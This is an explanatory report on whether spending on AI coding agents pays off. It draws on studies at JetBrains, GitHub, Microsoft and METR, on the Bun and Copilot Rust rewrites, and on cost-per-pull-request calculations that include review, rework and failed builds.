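At JetBrains, engineers who used more tokens tended to commit more, with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. But their token use also had a correlation of 0.32 with their commits in the seven weeks before the researchers had any token data. Much of the link probably reflects engineers who commit a lot in any period and also like using agents. This may also explain how Amazon could find a correlation that is little evidence of the value of tokens.

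### When 10% more commits is worth the money

A weak link between tokens and commits doesn't make tokens a bad purchase, because they can be cheap compared with an engineer's pay. Suppose that doubling token use really causes 10% more commits, and that these are worth 10% of the engineer's pay:

| | Engineer's pay | Token spending rises | Extra cost | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's minimum | $15,000 a month | from $85 to $170 | $85 | $1,500 |
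| Huang's standard | $500,000 a year | from $125,000 to $250,000 | $125,000 | $50,000 |

The $15,000 salary is illustrative. The extra tokens would pay for themselves many times over at Salesforce's level but lose $75,000 at Huang's. The researchers' range for the increase in commits is 2% to 25%, and Huang's engineer would break even only at the very top of that range.

Both calculations make a spending target look better than it is. The 10% comes from engineers who chose when to use an agent, and tokens that an engineer uses only to reach a minimum produce no commits. At $170 a month, the wasted tokens cost little, and the time an engineer spends inventing tasks for the agent probably costs the company more.

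### From 3% to 39%

Token use tracks commits only loosely, so some tokens must be used for work unconnected to commits. Agarwal and colleagues could not see what each request was for, so they estimated a lower and an upper limit for the share of these tokens.

The lower limit counts only the clearest cases. Engineers used agents in 1,599 engineer-weeks and made no commits in 207 of those. Most of the 207 were weeks of light use, perhaps because the engineer was away for part of the time. The lower limit includes only the 49 with above-median token use, which contained 3% of all tokens. This figure is too low because it excludes tokens used for work unrelated to commits in any week when the engineer made even one commit.

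For the upper limit, the researchers estimated what each engineer would use in a week without commits:

1. They fitted a curve to how an engineer's token use changes with the number of commits.
2. They followed the curve down to zero commits to get a baseline for each week.
3. They added up the baselines and divided by all the tokens that engineers had used.

Suppose an engineer uses 100 million tokens in a week with eight commits, and the curve predicts 40 million tokens for a week with no commits. The method then treats 40 million of the 100 million tokens as unconnected to commits.

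The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The researchers tried four and checked each against the weeks that really had no commits:

| Curve based on | Share unconnected to commits | Actual tokens in no-commit weeks, as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of commits | 89% | 62% |
| Square root of commits | 63% | 71% |
| Logarithm of commits | 42% | 91% |
| Logarithm, in joined segments | 39% | 96% |

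Token use climbs steeply over the first few commits of a week and then levels off. The first two curves cannot bend sharply enough to follow this, so they predict far too many tokens for weeks without commits. The last curve fits best and gives the 39% figure.

This 39% includes useful work. An agent has to read instructions and existing code before it can do anything, and the baseline includes that overhead even when a commit follows. It also includes research for changes that the engineer then wrote by hand, design, code review and work on programs outside the sample. Some of the rest is surely waste, such as failed attempts, but the method can't separate it from the useful work.

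More than 39% of the tokens could have been wasted, because the study did not check whether anyone needed the commits that the remaining 61% rose and fell with.

### What the engineers said they gained

JetBrains also ran an anonymous survey on AI tools, which 412 employees answered. Technical staff completed 197 evaluations of the two main coding agents, and 167 of these included answers about the past week.

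Respondents had used the agent for something other than coding in 89% of the evaluations. The most common uses were analyzing data (52%), brainstorming (49%) and researching a topic (44%). The median respondent reported saving 10 hours that week. People who had used the agent only for coding reported a median of 3 hours, while those with two or more other uses reported 10. If these answers are right, a count of commits leaves out much of the benefit.

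In 58% of evaluations, respondents also said the agent had let them complete tasks in the past month that they would otherwise have skipped. One had fixed a bug in a system without any previous knowledge of its code.

But 59% said the week's work had created "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value." The survey covered a single week, and learning can produce value later, so this result doesn't show whether the spending was worthwhile. Finding out would require surveying the same employees again after some months.

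AI use also takes up other people's time. Of the 299 respondents who answered a question about this, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had produced, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Among team leads, the share was 73%. Subtracting 1.6 from 10 doesn't give the net saving, because 1.6 is a mean, 10 is a median, and they come from different groups of respondents.

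The 10 hours may be an overestimate in any case, since they amount to a quarter of a 40-hour week and people judge their own time savings badly. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Saved time is also worth little to an employer unless it is used well. Rogelberg reports a survey of almost 12,000 workers by the consultancy BCG, in which half said they did not spend their saved time on other strategic projects.

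JetBrains is unusual because it sells AI coding tools. Its staff may have used some of the tokens to test its own products, and they may be more inclined than most to see the benefits. Its engineers also work on large, long-established programs, where AI may help less than on new ones. Engineers chose how much to use agents, so the link between tokens and commits is only an association. An engineer might use more tokens in a productive week, when there is more to do, or when a hard problem is going badly. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the people who reported the largest savings used the most tokens.

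### What a manager can use a token count for

Token counts are useful for planning costs. At JetBrains, largely the same engineers used the most tokens throughout a five-week period, and the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. A manager can predict fairly well whose bills will be large. That prediction needs revising whenever a new model comes out, because engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they worked only with a model that arrived during the study.

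Token counts are a less reliable measure of how widely a company has adopted AI, because the answer depends on how many tokens a person must use to count as an adopter. When the engineer Steve Yegge called Google's use of AI shallow, Google replied that 40,000 of its people used agents every week. Yegge answered with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Both could be right, since a few heavy users can account for most of the tokens while many colleagues use a little. The share of engineers who use an agent on most working days is steadier, and running a longer job doesn't raise it.

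Tokens per commit, which some analytics companies use to calculate a return, doesn't measure efficiency. A JetBrains engineer with twice the usual commits used only 1.2 times the usual tokens, so tokens per commit fell by 40%. The engineer looks more efficient in any busy week, whether or not the agent helped. The ratio also rises during a week of research, which uses tokens without producing commits, and falls when someone writes a commit by hand.

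Amazon's advice to its managers is more sensible than its claim about correlation. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company told managers to ask why the lightest users find little use for AI, and to check whether the heaviest users deliver proportionately more. Managers who follow this advice use the count only to decide where to start asking. Amazon also told engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing," which gives them less reason to pad the count.

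A company that wants to know what its token spending achieved has to record what the tokens were used for. Agarwal and colleagues recommend labeling each agent session with its task, so that the company can later compare the cost with the results, including those other than code. If a session was for a prototype, for example, the record should include whether anyone used the prototype to make a decision.

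## Following software from written code to actual use

A commit, the unit of output in the JetBrains study, is only an early step in making software. Suppose an engineer is adding reminders to a calendar app:

1. The engineer or an agent writes lines of code, usually across several files.
2. The engineer saves a group of related changes as a commit.
3. The engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the program that colleagues review and then merge or reject.
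4. The merged code joins the project, which lives in a repository, a store of the program's files and their history.
5. The team packages the project as a release, a numbered version that people can install.
6. People download the release, and some of them use the reminders.

An increase in output at one step carries through to the next only if the next step has spare capacity. Suppose a team opens 10 pull requests a week and its reviewers have time for 12. If agents double the team's output, it opens 20 pull requests but merges only 12. Proposed changes have risen by 100% and merged changes by 20%, and the review queue grows by eight pull requests every week.

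### Three generations of tools on GitHub

The most detailed evidence on how much of such gains carries through to software in use comes from GitHub, a website where engineers store and share code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 engineers there and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the engineer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, write and edit code while the engineer watches and approves. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, take a whole task and return a pull request (a proposed set of code changes).

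Engineers often adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active engineer who had opened a pull request on the matching date one year earlier. They drew the comparison group from the previous year because many engineers in the same year were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. They then compared how far each engineer in a pair had moved from their own earlier average.

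The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed. "Projects" means the number of different repositories an engineer worked on in a week.

| | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
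| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | none |
| All three added | 1,628% | 290% | 179% | 148% | 53% | 30% |

Articles about the study quote two sets of figures that are easy to confuse. All the tools together raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves.

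The rise in commits looks real. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters were still making 23% more commits at the end of the period. Even if busy periods explain that entire increase, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents remains.

Gains varied widely around the average. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of engineers and by 62% among the most active, who made about 20 commits a week. An employer with full-time engineers should probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

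The release figures are less certain. Few engineers publish releases, and the researchers had to leave out anyone who had published none in the 11 weeks before adoption. Of about 41,000 engineers who adopted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about 3,000 remained. Adopters of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while adopters of Codex and of GitHub's interactive agent showed no measurable increase. The difference may arise because Claude Code is a better tool or because it attracts engineers who would gain more from any tool.

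A count of releases also doesn't reflect their size. If a team publishes every second Friday, writing more code makes each release bigger but doesn't add releases. The 30% figure may therefore understate how much more software users received. Lines of code overstate it, since agents tend to write wordier code than people do.

### The bottleneck model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the work that arrives from the stage before with the effort people put in at the stage itself, such as reviewing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, more of one input doesn't help at all, just as extra wheels are useless to a factory that has run out of car bodies. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other. The researchers estimate that the elasticity is 0.25.

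In the standard formula, output is (*a*X^ρ + (1 − *a*)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where X is the AI-assisted input, H is human effort, *a* is the weight on X, and ρ is the elasticity minus one, divided by the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, the formula becomes:

Output = (0.5/X³ + 0.5/H³)^(−1/3)

| AI-assisted input (X) | Human effort (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
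| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.32 |

Doubling X raises output by about 21%. As X grows without limit, the term 0.5/X³ approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 26% above its starting level. The people at that stage keep output from rising past this limit, however good the agents are.

For a company that has already doubled X, doubling it again raises output by about 3%, while increasing human effort by 10% raises output by about 9%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that, for this reason, Demirer suggests managers make teams smaller and move people to the end of the process, where they merge, release and maintain software.

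Equal weights are only an illustration. To match the GitHub data, the researchers put a weight of about 0.75 on work from the previous stage and 0.25 on people's effort. They chose these values to fit the autocomplete results, starting from the rise in lines of code and applying the formula once for each later stage. The same calculation for interactive agents starts from their 741%:

| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
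|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, formula | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Autocomplete, measured | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents, formula | 58% | 32% | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Interactive agents, measured | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |

The formula fits autocomplete well, but the gains from interactive agents are two to three times as large as it predicts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help with the later stages as well as with writing code. The ceiling therefore rises as AI takes over more of the work that people do at each stage. The agents in this study are already old, since the engineers adopted them in 2025 and the data on their work end in March 2026.

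The good fit for autocomplete is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose two numbers to match five results. They call the model highly stylized. It also holds human effort fixed at every stage, whereas an engineer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing.

### More apps, but no more use

Released software may go unused, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces and measured how much use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. They measured use by downloads, or by the number of ratings in Apple's store, which does not publish downloads.

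| | New apps a month | Total early use | Share with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 before 2025, about 100,000 by April 2026 | Flat | From 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025, about 60,000 by mid-2026 | Flat | Slightly higher |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023, about 13,000 by mid-2026 | Falling, as it was before 2025 | From 18% to 31% |

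"Almost no users" means fewer than 10 ratings at Apple, 100 downloads at Google or 10 downloads at Chrome. The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, is an older site for desktop programs. It had neither a surge of new apps nor a rise in use.

The researchers offer two explanations. The extra apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish something that nobody has tested or improved. Or they may be as good as before but hard to find, because room in search rankings and people's attention have not grown along with the number of apps. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Following the same apps for a second year would help, since good apps that were slow to be discovered should eventually gain users.

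Some of the new software probably found a small audience, although not one large enough to increase total use. At Apple, the share of apps that reached 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of such apps still rises if the total grows by more than half, and by April 2026 the total had at least doubled from its earlier range. At Chrome, the number of extensions that reached 10 downloads almost certainly rose. Demirer and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude, from the growing share of apps that find no audience, that the new apps are not serving people's particular tastes better.

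For a company paying for agents to build a consumer app, the flat total is a clear warning that publishing more apps does not bring more customers. These figures don't show that AI-written software is worthless, because three months is a short time for an app to become known, and a better app can replace a worse one without anybody spending more time on apps.

### Software that never reaches a marketplace

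The largest omission is software that companies build for themselves or for other businesses. If a company has an agent write an expense tracker for internal use, the tracker won't appear in an app store or in GitHub's public records. If the company would otherwise have bought one, software sales also fall, so a real saving looks like weaker demand.

The most direct sign of this in Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), *The Customer Is the Builder*, comes from a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. In it, 32% of respondents reported that their organization had passed up a software product, or a single feature, because its staff could make it themselves with coding agents. Passing up one small purchase was enough to count, and McKinsey did not ask how much money was involved or whether the replacement worked.

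Most internal software does not appear to replace a purchase. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for engineers, surveyed 13,338 people who build software in-house. Of these, 77% were writing small scripts, 63% were writing tools for their own team, and only 19% said they were replacing a paid vendor. A tool for a team may still be valuable, but its value will appear in the team's work rather than in a lower software bill.

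National accounts show no move away from buying software. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay the engineers who write it, so the official figure does not change if the same engineers build twice as much with agents. The figures are therefore better evidence that companies are still buying software than that they are not building it themselves.

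Malo and colleagues compare the costs of buying and building software over the same period. Buying means paying for the subscription, the work of connecting and administering the product, and the cost of being tied to one supplier. Building means paying for the first version, testing, moving data, hosting, repairs and the expected damage from failures. Agents have clearly reduced the cost of the first version, but it is much less certain that they have reduced the other costs of building.

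A first version of a software product can be far from a finished one. In 12 days, contributors to the open-source Craft suite and their agents wrote 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications meant to compete with products such as Photoshop and Excel. According to the project's own plans, the applications are about 50% ready for real work, so a company could not yet rely on them to replace Excel.

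### Two rewrites that people use

Two much-discussed projects of 2026 delivered working software. In each, engineers had AI agents translate a large existing program into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, running about 64 copies at a time. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The new version fixed 128 bugs, ran 2% to 5% faster and used far less memory in some jobs. It also introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

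Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used, but part of his account is easy to check. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found a version of Bun containing 563 Rust file names. So by July the rewritten program was running on customers' machines, although Bun had released it only as a test version.

The saving is harder to establish than the delivery. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. At an illustrative $250,000 each, that is $750,000, which suggests a saving of $585,000. But Sumner also writes that the team would never have spent that year, and would realistically have kept the old version and gone on fixing its bugs. The return is therefore the value of the improvements to Bun's users, less the cost of the rewrite, and nobody has put a figure on that value. Prisma, a database company, said the new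 version handled memory and connection failures it had suffered with the old one. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed.

The most detailed criticism comes from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and has a long-running dispute with Sumner. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he concedes that the translation succeeded, which he had not expected. But he argues that Bun could have made the same gains in speed and size without changing language, and he questions whether tests that missed so many bugs in the old code can show that a million new lines are correct. Sumner answers that two more copies of Claude reviewed every line and that he read much of the code himself. Kelley's concern about the tests is still reasonable, because tests find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for.

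GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) reports that the rewrite produced 800,000 lines and says that one of this size was not affordable before agents, so here too the alternative was no rewrite. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, puts the work at about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in tokens. GitHub advertised it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues built some of the connecting code and reviewed the changes.

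InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team merged the work in 128 pull requests and kept publishing releases throughout. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no person read all of the new code. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new software ran three to six times faster in its standard mode. Customers may notice a much smaller speedup, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model's output.

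Neither rewrite faced the bottlenecks that hold back new software. The old program already defined what the new one should do, automated tests could check most of it, and millions of existing users were ready to receive the update. A company with an aging program, good tests and existing users can reasonably expect similar results. The same expectation doesn't extend to a company with an idea for a new product, because using agents won't show whether anyone wants it.

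Both token bills also exclude the salaries of the engineers who supervised the agents. Sumner's covers only the work up to the merge, so it leaves out the 11 rounds of security review that followed. The largest unknown is what it will cost over the next several years to maintain code that no one has read in full.

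## Counting the full cost of extra output

To calculate the cost of extra output, a company first has to know how much output AI added. Suppose a team merged 100 pull requests a month last year and merges 150 now that it uses AI. If the team would have reached 130 anyway, AI added 20 pull requests, not 50, and each one cost two and a half times as much as a simple before-and-after comparison would show.

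The 130 is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it from people, tasks or periods without AI.

### Randomized trials

A randomized trial splits people or tasks at random into two groups and allows AI in only one. With enough people or tasks, the groups should differ only in their use of AI, so any difference in results is the effect of AI.

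Early trials found large gains on small tasks. GitHub's own researchers had 95 engineers build a simple web server, and those with AI finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, notes that every later study of a broader group found a smaller gain. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 engineers at Google one realistic task, and AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial with 4,867 engineers at several companies, in which output rose by 26% on average, mostly because of junior staff.

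A trial can mislead if its task is unlike real work, or if it measures something that AI can change without getting more work done, such as lines of code. The research organization METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced engineers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers then chose at random, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the engineer could use AI.

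In one study, engineers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, since the engineers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. But their estimates of the effect were off by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

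### Why METR distrusted its next result

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 engineers and more than 800 tasks. The ten engineers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new engineers took 4% less time, with a margin of error from 15% less to 9% more.

METR (2026) published these figures in February but called them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup. Some engineers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours. METR thinks the true speedup was larger because the trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most.

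METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. Some engineers worked on other things while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports an overall speedup of about 6% in the trial, which rises to 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing engineers and tasks. Missing data will probably become a bigger problem as AI improves, because fewer engineers will agree to work without it.

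Surveys are easier to run, but they depend on the same unreliable self-estimates. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

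### Comparing engineers with themselves

A company that has already given AI to everyone can compare the same engineer's output in different weeks, as the JetBrains study did to set aside lasting differences in skill. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) made this comparison for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. The engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same hours of coding and web browsing.

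As at JetBrains, differences between weeks can still distort the result. An engineer who gets an easy task one week may both use AI more and finish more.

The researchers tested several other explanations. If people just had more energy in the heavy weeks, heavy use of Microsoft's AI in Word or Teams should also go with more pull requests, but it hardly did. If a team deadline were the cause, teammates' output should also rise, but it rose by only 1% to 2%. Neither test can rule out that the tasks were easier in those weeks. The estimate may also be too low, because holding coding hours constant leaves out any benefit from time saved.

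Another approach uses the record of people who never used AI tools to predict what AI users would have done without them. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found that Microsoft engineers who adopted agents in early January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than predicted over the next four months. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025, they found no effect, as they should have.

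But these engineers chose to adopt the agents. If many of them were also working toward a product launch that winter, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the launch on their output. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they say that more merged pull requests do not show that the tools were worth their cost.

### Staggered adoption

When engineers start using AI in different months, those who have not yet started can show what would have happened without it. Suppose Ana starts in March and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, or 1.5 times as many. Over the same months Ben, who has not started, goes from 20 to 24, or 1.2 times as many. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives an AI effect of 1.25, a gain of 25%.

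The calculation assumes that without AI, Ana's output would have grown as Ben's did. It fails if she started using AI in the same month she moved to an easier project. It also misses any benefit that reaches both of them, such as an automated reviewer that speeds up Ben's work. And once nearly everyone has adopted AI, the estimate depends on the few people who haven't, who may be unusual.

### A company that ordered twice the output

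*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses staggered adoption to study a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their merged pull requests within 12 months. The company did not limit their token use. The data cover 802 engineers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

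The average engineer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. That is 2.09 times as many, and the increase in merged pull requests was at least as large. The researchers' main estimates imply roughly this breakdown:

| Source of growth | Multiplies output by |
|---|---|
| Starting to use AI | 1.12 |
| Using it more | 1.30 |
| Growth shared by all engineers | 1.43 |
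| Total | 2.09 |

The first two rows multiply to 1.46, the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect on the engineers who used it. The shared growth may come from better models and automated review, or from something unrelated to AI, so the researchers put AI's effect on the company's output between 1.46 and 2.09. Stricter methods, which compare AI users only with engineers who had not yet started using AI, give about 1.2. This probably understates the effect, because few such engineers remained by 2026.

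The 1.30 figure for heavier AI use is less certain than the 1.12 figure for starting to use it. The quarter of engineers who used AI the most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But engineers who are producing a lot will also use more AI, so heavier use may not have caused all of that difference.

The researchers found little sign that engineers inflated the count, although an official target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, but it would have shrunk if engineers had been splitting their work into smaller pieces. Engineers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose little when the order came and more when each engineer started using AI.

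The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022 and 12% in older ones, but the 12% gain was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's 2025 result, which came from large, long-established projects.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load doubled, and automated review took over much of the work:

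| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same engineer. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer changes through careful human review. The slowest tenth of changes that received a careful review took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge.

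Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. This suggests that sudden, obvious failures did not become more common, but quality may still have declined in less obvious ways.

Engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per engineer rose to 2.6 times their old level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, though AI-written changes did not seem to be followed by more fixes than usual.

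Even if the share of changes that need reverting stays constant, the number of faults grows with volume. If 1% of changes need reverting, a company that makes 1,000 changes has 10 bad ones, and a company that makes 3,100 has 31. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and code that is merely hard to maintain may cause no trouble until years later.

### Twenty-seven times the old price

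Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per engineer to $856, about 20 times as much. Pull requests per engineer rose to about 1.7 times their July level. Taking July's spending and output as 1 each:

- Added spending: 20 − 1 = 19
- Added output: 1.7 − 1 = 0.7
- Cost per unit of added output: 19 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 27

So each added pull request cost about 27 times the old average tool cost per pull request. The new average is only about 12 times the old one (20 ÷ 1.7), so a manager who looks only at the average will miss more than half of the increase.

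Based on April's 44.3 pull requests, there were about 26 in July, at a tool cost of $1.60 each. The extra $814 a month in April paid for about 18 more pull requests, or roughly $45 each.

The $42 excludes Cursor, which engineers still used in July but the company had dropped by April. The old cost was therefore higher than $1.60, and the multiple of 27 is probably too high. The $45, however, is based on the assumption that AI caused all the growth since July. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, it added about 14 of April's 44.3 pull requests, and the full $856 bill comes to $61 per added pull request. If the stricter estimate of 1.2 is right, AI added about seven, at $116 each.

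Even $116 is small next to an engineer's pay. Suppose an engineer costs the company $15,000 a month and works 160 hours, or about $94 an hour. At July's rate of 26 pull requests a month, each one cost $577 in pay. Getting 18 more by hiring would take about 0.7 of another engineer, or $10,500 a month, compared with $814 for tokens. The 27-fold increase looks alarming mainly because the starting cost was tiny.

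The $45 is also an average over all the added spending. The last $100 may have bought much less than the first, and a company can find out only by varying its spending limits and comparing the results.

### Costs the invoice leaves out

Code review is probably the largest of these costs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, most of them engineers. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing code. At $94 an hour, eight hours a week costs about $3,250 a month, nearly four times the $856 token bill. Much of that review would happen without AI. But if AI had doubled the review load, which did double at He and colleagues' company, about $1,600 of the monthly cost would be new.

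Automated review may not reduce this cost. Respondents who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up, although overloaded reviewers may also be the most likely to use it. Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds, while He and colleagues found no increase.

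Screen recordings from METR's 2025 trial provide the clearest measurement of rework. Engineers who could use AI spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Output from newer models probably needs less correction.

Security costs are the hardest to estimate. He et al. had no data on security incidents, and the token bill for the Bun rewrite did not include its security reviews. A company can still work out what level of risk would matter. If one in 10,000 added pull requests led to a $500,000 breach, the expected cost would be $50 per added pull request, which is more than the tokens cost.

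Engineers may also lose their understanding of the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game using either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so that they had to write the code themselves. Students with the agent produced a more accurate first version but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a gap researchers conventionally call large.

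All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did little better than the others, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, former agent users did worse. The subjects were students using GPT-4.1, an old model, on code that was new to them, so the result doesn't show how much lost understanding would cost a company.

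Professionals report the same problem, however. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. The paper describes a "comprehension debt" that grows when agents add code faster than engineers can understand it. The company pays for this later, when someone has to repair code that nobody understands.

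During integration, programmers combine their changes and check that the whole program still works, using an automated build that assembles it and usually runs its tests. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports that the share of builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI-written code contributed to the decline.

With some assumed times, these costs can be added to the token bill for one extra pull request:

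| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Average of the added spending | $45 |
| Review | 30 minutes, assumed | $47 |
| Rework | One hour for one change in five, assumed | $19 |
| Failed builds | 29% of builds, 20 minutes each, assumed | $9 |
| Total | | $120 |

The total leaves out the costs of security and lost understanding, and it assumes that the author's pay stays the same. On these figures, an added pull request is worth making if it brings the company clearly more than $120. Many may not bring in that much, since releases on GitHub rose far less than pull requests did. The total depends most on review time. If a careful review takes three hours instead of 30 minutes, the total rises to about $355, and tokens make up an eighth of it.

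## Deciding how capable a model to pay for

A stronger model usually costs more per token, but it can reduce the checking and rework that made up most of the $120 cost of an extra pull request. A buyer should compare models by the cost of a usable result, including people's time.

### Cost per accepted result

An accepted result is one that the buyer would use as it stands. Suppose a person checks every attempt, and the model tries again after each rejection. A model with an acceptance rate of 50% then needs two attempts on average, and one with a rate of 20% needs five:

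Cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ acceptance rate

In the opening example, the cheaper model cost 32 cents an attempt and solved 45% of its tasks, while the stronger one cost 85 cents and was assumed to solve 70%. Excluding the cost of checking, an accepted result costs 71 cents from the cheaper model and $1.21 from the stronger one. If an engineer on $94 an hour spends one minute on each check, those costs rise to $4.20 and $3.46. The stronger model costs less per accepted result once a check takes more than about 24 seconds.

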